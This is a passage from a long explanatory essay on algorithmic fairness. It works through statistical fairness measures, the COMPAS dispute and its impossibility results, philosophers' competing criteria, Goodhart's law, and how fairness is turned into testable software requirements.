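2. It still can't decide after Claire's retest, so Bridget and the improved Claire are equally far from Alice.
3. The improved Claire is therefore exactly as far from Alice as the original Claire was.
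4. But the improved Claire is a better applicant than the original, so she must be closer to Alice.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other only because steps 1 and 2 treat being unable to decide as a sign of equality, which the small-improvement test gave us reason to reject. Any two towns on a map are some distance apart, though neither need be better than the other. We could likewise chart applicants by charity work and academic achievement, and 20 extra points would move Claire a little further along one axis. Fleisher's argument shows that no single score can both rank the applicants and match the committee's judgments, but it doesn't show that similarity can't be a distance.

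A more modest worry remains, because there may be no exact answer to how far apart Bridget and Claire are. Suppose reasonable answers range from 0.1 to 0.3. If the system gives them chances of admission that differ by 0.05, it treats them fairly on any of these answers, and a difference of 0.5 would be unfair on any of them. Reasonable people could disagree about a difference of 0.2, but an engineer could still test for the clear cases.

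Rankings can also accommodate incommensurable values if they are partial orderings, which rank some pairs and leave others unranked. Sahlgren and Laitinen imagine a company that wants to hire an ethicist and is considering two philosophers, Alex and Bill, and a computer scientist, Connie. It may be impossible to say whether Connie is better than Alex. But if a fourth candidate, Don, is a clearly weaker philosopher than Alex and Bill, he is plausibly worse than Connie too. The company can reject Don and choose among the others by lottery or for some further reason. Finnish law, for example, allows an employer to prefer someone from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications".

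A partial ordering also gives engineers a testable requirement that software never choose an applicant over someone who is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. An auditor could count the violations. With many criteria, though, this requirement would rarely apply. If ten criteria were unrelated, one applicant would beat the other on all ten in only 1 of every 512 random pairs. Fleisher adds that a partial ordering doesn't show how large the differences between people are.

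The employer could decide more cases by sorting applicants into broad bands and treating everyone in a band as equal. But two nearly identical people might then fall on opposite sides of a boundary and be treated very differently, which is what individual fairness was meant to prevent. So fairness can still be tested despite incommensurability, but the tests are less precise and leave some choices to human judgment.

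### When the score becomes the goal

A valid measure may stop being valid once people have a reason to improve their score. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American school districts that used pupils' test scores to decide which teachers to keep. Schools then manipulated their scores, and teachers concentrated on the test at the expense of a broader education.

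Software can have the same effect without anyone cheating. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) examines programs that predict as accurately as possible while meeting a fairness measure. Suppose a medical test finds 60 of 100 sick people in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, with no false alarms in either. A program could equalise these rates by ignoring a random quarter of the positive results in B, but 20 more sick people would then go untreated and nobody in A would be better off.

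Whether adjusting for a gap between groups helps depends on what caused the gap. If managers had marked down everyone in one group by about the same amount, Weerts and colleagues think lowering the passing score for that group could correct the injustice. The measure contains no information about the cause, so a program that optimizes only for the measure can't distinguish this case from one where the gap has a different cause.

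The best reply to Goodhart is that people can check targets against independent evidence. If a basketball team paid recruits by height, some would wear thick soles, but the coach could measure them barefoot. The health-care study was such a check. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it confirmed the bias in data on 3.7 million patients. They then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Such checks can also use much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a method that used a sample of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of several targets.

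The 84% figure needs some caution for the reason Goodhart gave. The new target included a prediction of health, so unsurprisingly it did well when the researchers counted illnesses. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings would be a more independent test, and the original study found Black patients worse off on both.

Auditors also have to examine the choice of target. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that auditors may certify the wrong aim if they start after an institution has chosen what to predict. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the chosen quantity represents the social goal. An auditor who asked these questions about the health-care algorithm might have noticed the difference between cost and need without analysing any data.

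Companies may aim at whatever they know auditors will measure. Auditors can make this harder by using several measures and not announcing all of them in advance, though a determined company might still find a way around them. Goodhart's law gives us a reason to trust a good score less when somebody was under pressure to achieve it. How much less depends on how easily they could have raised the score without making the system fairer.

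## Do statistical measures define fairness, indicate it or miss it?

A good score on one measure is also hard to interpret when the same system scores badly on another reasonable measure, as happened in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS.

Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but of different kinds. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, while white defendants who reoffended were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants who reoffended to have a low-risk rating.

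Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants rated high-risk, about the same share of each race reoffended, so the program met predictive parity. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) quotes the company's explanation that the gap in errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differed.

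Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the records of 6,150 defendants and found that COMPAS roughly met predictive parity but had unequal error rates. Both findings held whether high risk meant a score above 4, as ProPublica defined it, or above 7.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that some gap was unavoidable. For a group of N people with base rate p, TPR is the true positive rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of the system's selections that are correct.

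1. N × p people have the property, and the system correctly selects N × p × TPR of them.
2. For every correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the system wrongly selects N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV people.
3. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the N × (1 − p) people who lack the property.

N cancels out, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender from the first section has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups, but the groups' base rates are 0.6 and 0.3.

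- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30
- Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.086

In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for both groups, its false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Most of the remaining gap arose because COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders as high-risk.

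Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group. Suppose also that people with the property have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that people without it have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so in each group

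p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). With the lender's base rates, x must equal 1.5 × (1 − y) in group A and 0.43 × (1 − y) in group B. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that the system predicts perfectly. The other way out is for the groups to have equal base rates, because the two equations are then the same.

A yes-or-no system can sometimes have the same PPV, TPR and FPR in both groups without predicting perfectly. If the lender approved only 30 people in A and 15 in B, and all of them repaid, the PPV would be 100% in both groups, the TPR 50% and the FPR zero. The approval rates would still differ, because an approval rate equals p × TPR/PPV. Even a perfect lender would approve 60% of A and 30% of B.

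Several of the measures can improve together, even though these results rule out meeting all of them at once. Suppose the lender finds better data and still approves 60 people in A and 30 in B, but now 54 and 27 of them repay. PPV and TPR rise from 80% to 90% in both groups. The false positive rates fall to 15% and 4.3%, so the gap between them halves, from about 21 percentage points to 11. Kleinberg and colleagues add that scores can come close to meeting all their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They also note that the conflict arises for human judges as much as for software.

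Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", because how much a gap in false positive rates matters depends on what officials do with the ratings. She considers a simple policy under which everyone rated high risk gets a heavier penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk rating adds 30 days in jail, and the false positive rates are 40% and 20%, people who would not reoffend spend six more days in jail on average if they belong to the group with the higher rate. If a high-risk rating brings free counselling instead, the same gap benefits that group.

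### Could one of the measures be necessary?

Fairness may still be possible if most of the conflicting measures are not requirements of fairness. Several philosophers take this view and try to identify the measure that a system must do well on to be fair.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for calibration with an example about coins. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to one of two rooms. A program uses each coin's label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The numbers below, which Fleisher repeats in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, give the two rooms the same base rate but very different results.

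| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Correct share among those | 75% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Expected mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

No program could predict these coins better, and nobody has been unfair to the people in room B. Yet the predictions fail every parity measure in the table. They do satisfy calibration, because the labels are accurate in both rooms. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that only calibration might be necessary for fairness.

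In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she made with three colleagues. They point out that a coin's label describes that coin's own chances, whereas a lender infers what one applicant will do from what other people did. They think such inferences raise questions of fairness that the coins do not. Fleisher answers that the example would still work if we labelled each coin according to how others from the same factory run had landed. That seems right, but the rooms differ from real groups in another way. People end up in room B by chance, while schools, employers and police forces greatly affect who gets a high risk score. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but not how often they do.

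A system can also be calibrated and plainly unfair, as the philosopher Benjamin Eva illustrates with redlining, the practice of denying loans to people from Black neighbourhoods. Suppose that 20% of borrowers in a poor district default and 10% in a rich one, whatever their race. A bank gives everybody in the poor district a risk score of 0.6 and everybody in the rich one 0.1. Of 100 Black applicants, 80 live in the poor district, compared with 20 of 100 white applicants. Black and white borrowers with the same score default at the same rate, so the scores meet a weaker version of calibration, which doesn't require the rate to equal the score. But the average score is 0.50 for Black applicants and 0.20 for white ones, a gap of 30 percentage points, although their default rates of 18% and 12% differ by only 6 points.

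Eva's own criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports his view that this is "at least a necessary condition" of fairness. It identifies what is wrong with the bank's scores, but only because they exaggerate. If the bank changed 0.6 to 0.2, the averages would be 0.18 and 0.12, exactly matching the default rates. The scores would also be fully calibrated, and the bank would still be judging people entirely by where they live. (In a later paper, *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva connects his criterion to the idea of treating similar people similarly.)

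Base rate tracking may not be necessary for fairness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose more risk than others, and most people think screening everyone is what makes the process fair. Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which houses need treatment for lead paint. Missing a poisoned child is terrible and treatment is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the scores violate both calibration and base rate tracking, but nobody has grounds for complaint.

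Hedden and Eva could reply that "treat every house" is a decision, not an estimate of risk, and that the city could estimate risk accurately and still treat every house. This reply is reasonable, and Hedden says explicitly that he is writing about predictions. But if the requirement covers only predictions, it is less useful to a defendant or a borrower, who usually complains about a decision.

### Hinsch's single criterion

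The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch includes decisions in his account of fairness but requires only one formal test. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), he argues that a system treats people equally when its predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group. Favourable predictions should be correct equally often in each group, and so should unfavourable ones. He assumes that the system has a legitimate purpose and sound data, and adds that nobody's risk of error should be unreasonably high.

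Hinsch treats two other requirements as matters of distributive justice. The burdens a system places on individuals must be proportionate to what it achieves, and its overall effects must fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society. A hiring program could therefore be procedurally fair and still contribute to an unjust shortage of women in senior jobs. Hinsch has a narrower idea of procedural fairness than Leventhal, since a system could meet Hinsch's test without giving anyone a chance to correct a mistake.

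Hinsch's main argument is that decision-makers should estimate the risk of error from what they know. A bank knows what it has predicted about each applicant, but a false positive rate describes people who lack the predicted property, and if the bank knew who those people were, it wouldn't need a prediction. Hinsch contrasts the bank with an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff can't take his word for it. Hinsch sees no general duty to act on what other people know about themselves.

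He also argues that a gap in error rates may come from different base rates or from worse predictions about one group, and that we have to look at how reliable the predictions are to find out which. In 2023 he accepted error rates as an index of fairness, but he now considers that a mistake.

The argument about knowledge is convincing for someone deciding on the next applicant, but weaker for an auditor, who looks back at past cases and often knows how they turned out. Reliability is also ambiguous. In Hedden's example, predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in one room and 60% in the other, although the base rates are equal and the program reads every label accurately. Hinsch allows some tolerance, but 15 points would be generous, so a program that treats everybody fairly appears to fail his test.

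The lender's approvals meet predictive parity, but Hinsch is most concerned with people who suffer from a wrong prediction. Of the 40 people refused in group A, 12 (30%) would have repaid, compared with 6 of the 70 (8.6%) refused in group B. The test therefore shows, unexpectedly, that the lender's refusals are less reliable for group A, which gets twice as many loans as group B.

Correcting this would make things worse for good borrowers in group B. Suppose each group has 300 applicants, with the same base rates as before. The lender could make its predictions 80% reliable in both groups as follows.

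| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 50 |
| Approved who repay | 160 | 40 |
| Refused | 100 | 250 |
| Refused who would have defaulted | 80 | 200 |
| Share of all would-be repayers who get a loan | 89% | 44% |

Hinsch would accept the last row as a necessary consequence of fair prediction when base rates differ, and would ask whether it is distributively just. This position is consistent, but calling the procedure fair would give little comfort to a reliable borrower in group B, who is half as likely to get a loan as a reliable borrower in group A.

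A single test would have the practical advantage of stopping what Hinsch calls "fairness shopping". If several conflicting measures are equally acceptable, a company can report whichever suits its business. Hinsch is right to worry about this, but a regulator could prevent it by prescribing any one measure, so the worry is no reason to think that reliability is the correct one.

### Which groups?

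Hinsch wants equal reliability across all demographic groups, and each person belongs to many. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) says she thinks this multiple membership undermines the usual argument for calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whoever receives it. She points out that scores calibrated by race may not be calibrated by age, or by race and age together.

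Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have a risk score of 0.5, and that half of each race is young.

| | Black defendants who reoffend | White defendants who reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Old | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The score is perfectly calibrated by race. But to a judge who also knows the defendants' ages, a score of 0.5 indicates an 80% chance of reoffending for young Black defendants and 60% for young white ones, while among old defendants the chance is higher for white ones. So calibration by race doesn't even ensure that a score indicates the same thing about a particular person whatever their race.

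Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rules of probability don't determine which rate is that person's own. Hu argues that people who appeal to the meaning of scores assume an answer. Engineers can't solve the problem by calibrating for every group either, because only a perfect predictor could meet that standard. If a system makes any mistakes, we can define a group that contains only the people it was wrong about, and the scores will not be calibrated for that group.

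That last group is artificial, since nobody could identify its members in advance. An engineer could more sensibly require calibration for groups that matter socially, and for combinations such as young Black men, as long as each has enough people to measure. This answers the practical worry fairly well, but not Hu's main objection, because the engineer now needs a reason for choosing those groups, and calibration can't provide one. Hu thinks the other group measures have the same difficulty whenever people use them to judge fairness to an individual.

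### Measures as evidence

If a fair system can fail any of these measures, it may be better to treat them as evidence about fairness. Hellman, as mentioned earlier, treats the ratio of false positives to false negatives this way. A system that errs toward caution with one group and leniency with another may weigh the two groups' interests differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Babic and Johnson King similarly argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and that an unequal ratio of errors is a reason to suspect that someone cares less about one of them.

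The lender's ratio is the same in both groups if we count people, but Hedden states Hellman's measure as a ratio of rates, which gives 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, in group A and 0.086/0.20, or 0.43, in group B. On that version, the lender looks suspicious, and so does Hedden's harmless coin program, which has a ratio of 3 in one room and 1 in the other. Hellman claims only that a difference is a reason to look further, so the coin example doesn't refute her.

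Fleisher extends this treatment to all the measures, collecting counterexamples to each and showing that they are easy to produce. In one, from the philosopher Clinton Castro, a city offers free anger management counselling to defendants who seem likely to commit violence. Because men are more likely to be violent, a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women receive an offer. The false positive rates are therefore unequal, yet hardly anyone would call the offers unfair to either sex.

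Fleisher compares a statistical measure to a fingerprint on a murder weapon, which is useful but fallible evidence. The murderer may have worn gloves, and an innocent person's fingerprint may be on the knife. He recommends using the moral principles that apply to a system and what is known about its setting to work out what results a fair system would produce there, then investigating any surprising results.

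Unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness when fewer fair systems have them. Suppose that 25 of 100 lending systems are unfair, and that 20 of those 25 have unequal false positive rates. If base rates are equal, perhaps only 5 of the 75 fair systems have such a gap, so a system with a gap has a 20 in 25, or 80%, chance of being unfair. If base rates differ a great deal, 60 of the 75 fair systems might have a gap too. The chance that a system with a gap is unfair is then 20 in 80, or 25%, the same as for all 100 systems. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody has a list of systems known to be fair.

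Fleisher applies this reasoning to a credit score that helps people judge whether they can afford a loan. We should expect a fair score to be calibrated. If we also know that base rates differ, we should expect unequal false positive rates, so that inequality is no evidence of unfairness. Yet he thinks the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is strong evidence of unfairness, and outweighs the scores' calibration, because jailing harmless people is so serious.

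The two verdicts are hard to reconcile. The seriousness of a mistake affects what we should do about it, but not how likely a fair program is to make it. Anyone who knows the base rates and the reliability of COMPAS could have predicted much of the gap with Chouldechova's formula. Fleisher's better explanation is that the difference in base rates itself results from injustice, such as unequal economic opportunities and biased policing. The gap would then be evidence about American society and its criminal justice system more than about the program.

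Fleisher's account does give a useful warning to engineers, who often build a measure into training so that the program must satisfy it. COMPAS would have equal false positive rates if it gave high-risk ratings to enough white defendants who would not reoffend, but no Black defendant would be better off. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it changes the evidence of fairness without changing how fair the program is.

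Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend the rival view that fairness does require meeting a statistical measure, but that the setting determines which one. They hold that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits such as race. For example, if a school gives cash to students who would otherwise drop out, need justifies the grant, so students with the same need should face the same error rates, whatever their race. Fleisher objects that a school might fairly favour Black students to redress past wrongs, which would make the error rates unequal. Loi and colleagues could answer that past wrongs are then part of what justifies the grants. Fleisher thinks such answers rescue the theory only by dividing settings ever more finely.

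The two views are similar in practice, since both require a moral judgment about the setting before anyone chooses a measure. But Loi and colleagues take a failed test to show that the system is unfair, while Fleisher thinks the system may still be fair.

### Is the algorithm the right thing to judge?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan helped to write a standard textbook on fairness measures and calls the experience an "exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) says that people who ask whether an algorithm is fair may be asking about the program's statistics or about the whole system of decisions. He thinks the statistics have only a tenuous connection with what happens to people. Judging the whole system also requires studying the officials, the organisation and the people affected. He considers it effectively a category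 error to treat the statistics as an answer about the whole system.

An example from Kentucky supports him. When the state introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, although within any one county releases rose by similar amounts for both races. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the scores by releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this cause, since the gap did not come from the scores being more biased than the judges had been.

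Narayanan also points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, judges would still be jailing people for what they might do in future, which many legal scholars think is wrong whatever the defendant's race. He doubts that many automated hiring tools work at all. Reporters tested one that scores videos of job applicants and found that adding glasses or a bookshelf to the same video greatly changed the score. Like the bank clerk who tossed a coin, a tool that picked applicants at random would treat every group alike on average, so a useless product could pass a common kind of bias audit.

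These are good reasons to look beyond the program, but "category error" is too strong. People sensibly call an exam question biased without first studying the whole university. Narayanan himself mentions that Amazon scrapped a program for screening job applications because it was biased against women, and he counts this among the few cases where treating the problem as a discriminatory algorithm was adequate. A more defensible version of his claim is that a program's statistics are seldom enough to settle whether the decisions are fair. He has elsewhere called fairness measures "at best diagnostics".

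Narayanan's alternative requires a great deal of measurement. The Kentucky finding came from comparing release rates by county and race. He wants more cost–benefit analysis of whole systems, including costs that few researchers have studied, such as the staff time needed to explain decisions and hear appeals. He praises the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a certain crime and spending a certain time in jail. The answers implied that jail before trial is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people that dangerous. Parity measures would not show how the harm of jail compares with the harm of crime, which bears on whether detention is just. The survey's results are open to dispute, however, because people may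 be bad at imagining either experience.

Narayanan doesn't think better statistics can settle every question about fairness. He cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and discover their priorities only by choosing between actual policies. Machine learning, by contrast, requires somebody to state the goal first. When Amazon offered free same-day delivery mainly in areas that were cheap to serve, white residents of some cities were much more likely than Black residents to be eligible. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how much of that gap a company must close, though people could debate the gap only because journalists had measured it.

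Green makes a similar case about the conflict between measures. He calls the usual approach "formal" because it considers only the moment of decision, and proposes a "substantive" approach that also considers what leads up to the decision and what follows from it. In his best argument, he imagines a program that predicts reoffending perfectly. It would have equal error rates and equal reliability for both races, but in Chouldechova's data it would rate 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones as high-risk. Green attributes this difference to past and present discrimination, so jailing people based on the ratings would punish Black communities for conditions that others had imposed on them.

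He recommends reducing the differences between groups before anyone makes a decision, for instance by funding schools more equally. He also recommends reducing the harm of an unfavourable decision, for instance by creating more ways to live comfortably without a college degree. For bail, the second reform could mean offering high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them. The false positive rates might be as unequal as before, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

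Green's reforms would make the impossibility result matter less, rather than provide the escape from it that he describes. Groups can have different base rates without any oppression, and the measures will then conflict whatever the consequences. His reforms may also take decades, while a judge with twenty defendants to see today needs some way to decide which to release. Still, he is right that a debate about the best error rate can distract people from asking why anyone is in jail before trial.

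Green's approach also relies on measurement. He rejects turning substantive equality into a formula for a program to satisfy, but his argument begins with measured differences between groups in schooling and reoffending. If a city replaced jail with support, finding out whether the reform had worked would require counting how many people reoffended, missed court dates or lost their jobs.

### Accuracy and past injustice

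The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone take an intermediate position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it for the disadvantaged group without unreasonably harming predictions for the other. They argue that using such a model reinforces existing injustice, especially if past injustice caused the lower accuracy. An engineer can measure the difference in accuracy, but needs to know some history and politics to judge whether it is unfair.

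For the speech recogniser discussed earlier, ordinary training gave the lowest average error, but minimax training halved the errors for the rare accent and raised the error rate for other speakers by only two percentage points. Choosing the ordinary model is probably unfair if speakers with the rare accent have long faced discrimination. But if the accent belongs to an aristocracy, Lazar and Stone's principle gives no reason to object to that choice, even though the figures are the same.

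Lazar and Stone's principle is more informative than a bare demand for equality, and it doesn't require an engineer to reform society before releasing a product. It does require an estimate of how good the model could have been, a judgment about how much loss to the advantaged group is reasonable, and a choice of what to count as accuracy. COMPAS had roughly the same overall error rate for Black and white defendants, so by that standard it was no less accurate for Black defendants. But if wrongly rating someone high risk is worse than wrongly rating someone low risk, because it can put a harmless person in jail, COMPAS served Black defendants worse. The principle would then require Northpointe to find out how far it could reduce those mistakes, and how much the change would harm everyone else.

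## How is fairness written into requirements, tests and legal thresholds?

A software team with a release date has to put in writing how much accuracy one group should give up for another, even though philosophers can leave that question open. The requirement "The system shall treat applicants fairly" is too vague to test. Making it testable takes several choices, each of which leaves out some aspect of fairness.

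### From a good intention to a testable line

Suppose the lender's engineers start from that sentence and make these choices.

| Part | The engineers' choice | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse | Interest rates, loan sizes, how staff speak to people |
| People | Everyone who completes an application | People who gave up halfway or never heard of the loan |
| Groups | A and B | Smaller groups, such as older women in B |
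| Measure | True positive rate parity | People who would default because of an earlier injustice |
| Threshold | A gap of at most five percentage points | Any smaller gap |
| Data | Applications from January to June 2027 | Later applicants, who may be different |
| Date | A test in July 2028, after a year of payments | Borrowers who stop paying in the thirteenth month |

They end up with this requirement:

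> Among people who apply between January and June 2027 and would keep up their payments for a year, the approval rates of groups A and B differ by no more than five percentage points. The lender tests this in July 2028.

The threshold is the most arbitrary part. True positive rate parity can be justified on the grounds that everyone who would repay a loan is equally deserving of one, but that doesn't justify choosing five percentage points over two or ten.

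Getting the data is the hardest part. To measure true positive rates instead of guessing them, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. On the earlier figures, 92 of those 110 people would default, so if the lender picked 11 of the 110 at random, it should expect about nine to default.

Even if the engineers knew who would repay, 200 applicants would be too few. If the true positive rate were 80% in both groups, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend more than 17 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 1,230 applicants in each group.

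The engineers might well give up and compare approval rates, which they know immediately. That would replace true positive rate parity with demographic parity, which rests on a different idea of what applicants are owed. They would have switched because of a deadline rather than a moral argument.

They also need a second requirement, such as "approve at least 75% of applicants who would repay in each group", because refusing everybody would satisfy the first. Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens if the gap is seven points.

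### Moving a requirement to a new setting

Engineers usually treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore whatever surrounds it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this habit fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers rather than of the tools inside them. The paper describes five traps that the habit leads to.

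The portability trap is reusing a system in a setting it wasn't designed for. Programmers are especially likely to fall into it because they learn to admire code that works anywhere. Suppose the lender sells its software to a benefits agency, which retrains it to select claims for fraud investigation and keeps the requirement of equal true positive rates. A positive decision is now an accusation instead of a loan, so the requirement means that investigators must catch the same share of cheats in each group. The agency could flag 2% of honest claimants in one group and 20% in the other and still meet it.

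Selbst and colleagues compare this with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The designers hadn't considered how villages might share a generator or pay for electricity. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts in different places may have concerns too different for one system to serve both, and that labelling code "fair" encourages people to reuse it without checking.

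The agency can still reuse the lender's program for calculating the gap between two rates, but it needs to choose the measure and threshold again. One remedy would be to name the setting in the requirement and treat the requirement as void once the system is used in a different one.

The other four traps can catch a system that never moves:

- The framing trap is to test only part of the process. If the software recommends 80% of would-be repayers in both groups, but loan officers overrule a quarter of those recommendations in group B, only 60% of the good borrowers in B get a loan.
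- The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of their race is illegal even if the employer could lawfully have fired the same person for another reason, so the outcome alone can't show whether the firing was lawful.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour. A judge who sees a number for how dangerous a defendant is may give less weight to other purposes of sentencing, such as rehabilitation, that have no number.
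- The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be software. A team that begins with the program never asks whether to build one.

Selbst and colleagues don't say how much of the setting a team must include, and they admit that no one can include everything. They advise including at least one social element along with the technical ones. For the lender, this could mean testing the loan officers' final decisions instead of the software's recommendations, which is no harder.

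### Learning what one values by choosing

Charles Lindblom, the political scientist whom Narayanan cites, thought that officials couldn't agree on all their values first, as a team might hope to do to avoid these problems. *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959) imagines an official responsible for policy on inflation. He could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much each is worth in terms of the others. He could then compare all possible policies, including abolishing prices and markets. Or he could start with the simple goal of keeping prices level, add a few others such as full employment, and ignore the rest.

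Lindblom thought that real officials do something like the latter. His table, reproduced in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, describes choosing values and analysing policies as "closely intertwined". *Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment of his work, concludes that his criticism of the conventional method has held up well.

The lender's managers probably can't say how many extra defaults they would accept to narrow the gap between groups by one point. But suppose the engineers show them three working versions.

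| | Gap in true positive rates | Defaults per 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 9 points | 18 |
| Version 2 | 3 points | 21 |
| Version 3 | 1 point | 30 |

If the managers choose version 2, they learn that they would accept three defaults to close the gap by six points, but not another nine to close it by two more. A threshold of three points would then record a decision they had actually made. The managers and a civil rights group might also agree on version 2 for quite different reasons. *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* (Social Science Works) attributes to Lindblom the view that people who disagree about a policy's purposes can often agree on the means.

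The danger is that a company can set the threshold at whatever level its product already passes. The managers are also making trade-offs that affect whether other people get loans, and comparing three versions of a program leaves out the option of not using one. A sensible compromise would be to fix a few limits before building the software, such as a minimum approval rate for good borrowers in each group, settle the rest by comparing prototypes, and then run the final test on new data.

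### Changing one field at a time

Some fairness tests need neither real applicants nor knowledge of who would repay a loan. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a program that invents inputs for a piece of software and runs the software on them. Themis then changes only a trait such as sex or race, runs the software again, and counts how often the output changes. If the decision changes for 60 of 1,000 imaginary applicants, the software has a causal discrimination score of 6%.

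This can detect decisions based on sex that a comparison of approval rates misses. Suppose 30 of those 60 people would get the loan only if the form said "female" and the other 30 only if it said "male". The two approval rates would be equal, although the software had decided 60 cases by sex.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems that predicted either Americans' incomes or Germans' credit ratings. Some of the systems were designed to avoid discrimination. One, trained not to discriminate by sex, had a gap of 0.52 percentage points between men's and women's results, but changing a person's sex altered 11.27% of its outputs, and changing their race altered 38.40%. When the same method was used to avoid discrimination by race instead, changing race altered only 1.78% of outputs, so a requirement about one trait may do nothing for another.

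The most alarming score, 98.1%, should be interpreted with caution. It is the share of imaginary people for whom changing race and country together could alter one ordinary model's result. Themis counts a person if any other combination changes the result, and the census data include five races and dozens of countries, so each person had about 200 chances to get a different result.

The method also requires the software to have a field to change. A program that never receives anyone's race will score zero, even if it relies on postcodes that reveal race almost as well. Galhotra and colleagues say Themis could have warned Amazon about its same-day delivery areas, but they also say Amazon's software did not explicitly consider race. Changing race would therefore have altered nothing. Amazon would have had to compare results across real neighbourhoods. Themis can do this in principle, but the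 researchers didn't evaluate that use.

Invented people may also be unrealistic, as Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge. Age and education are correlated, for example, so changing one alone might produce a teenager with a doctorate. A changed result for someone who couldn't exist harms nobody, though it may still reveal a fault in the program.

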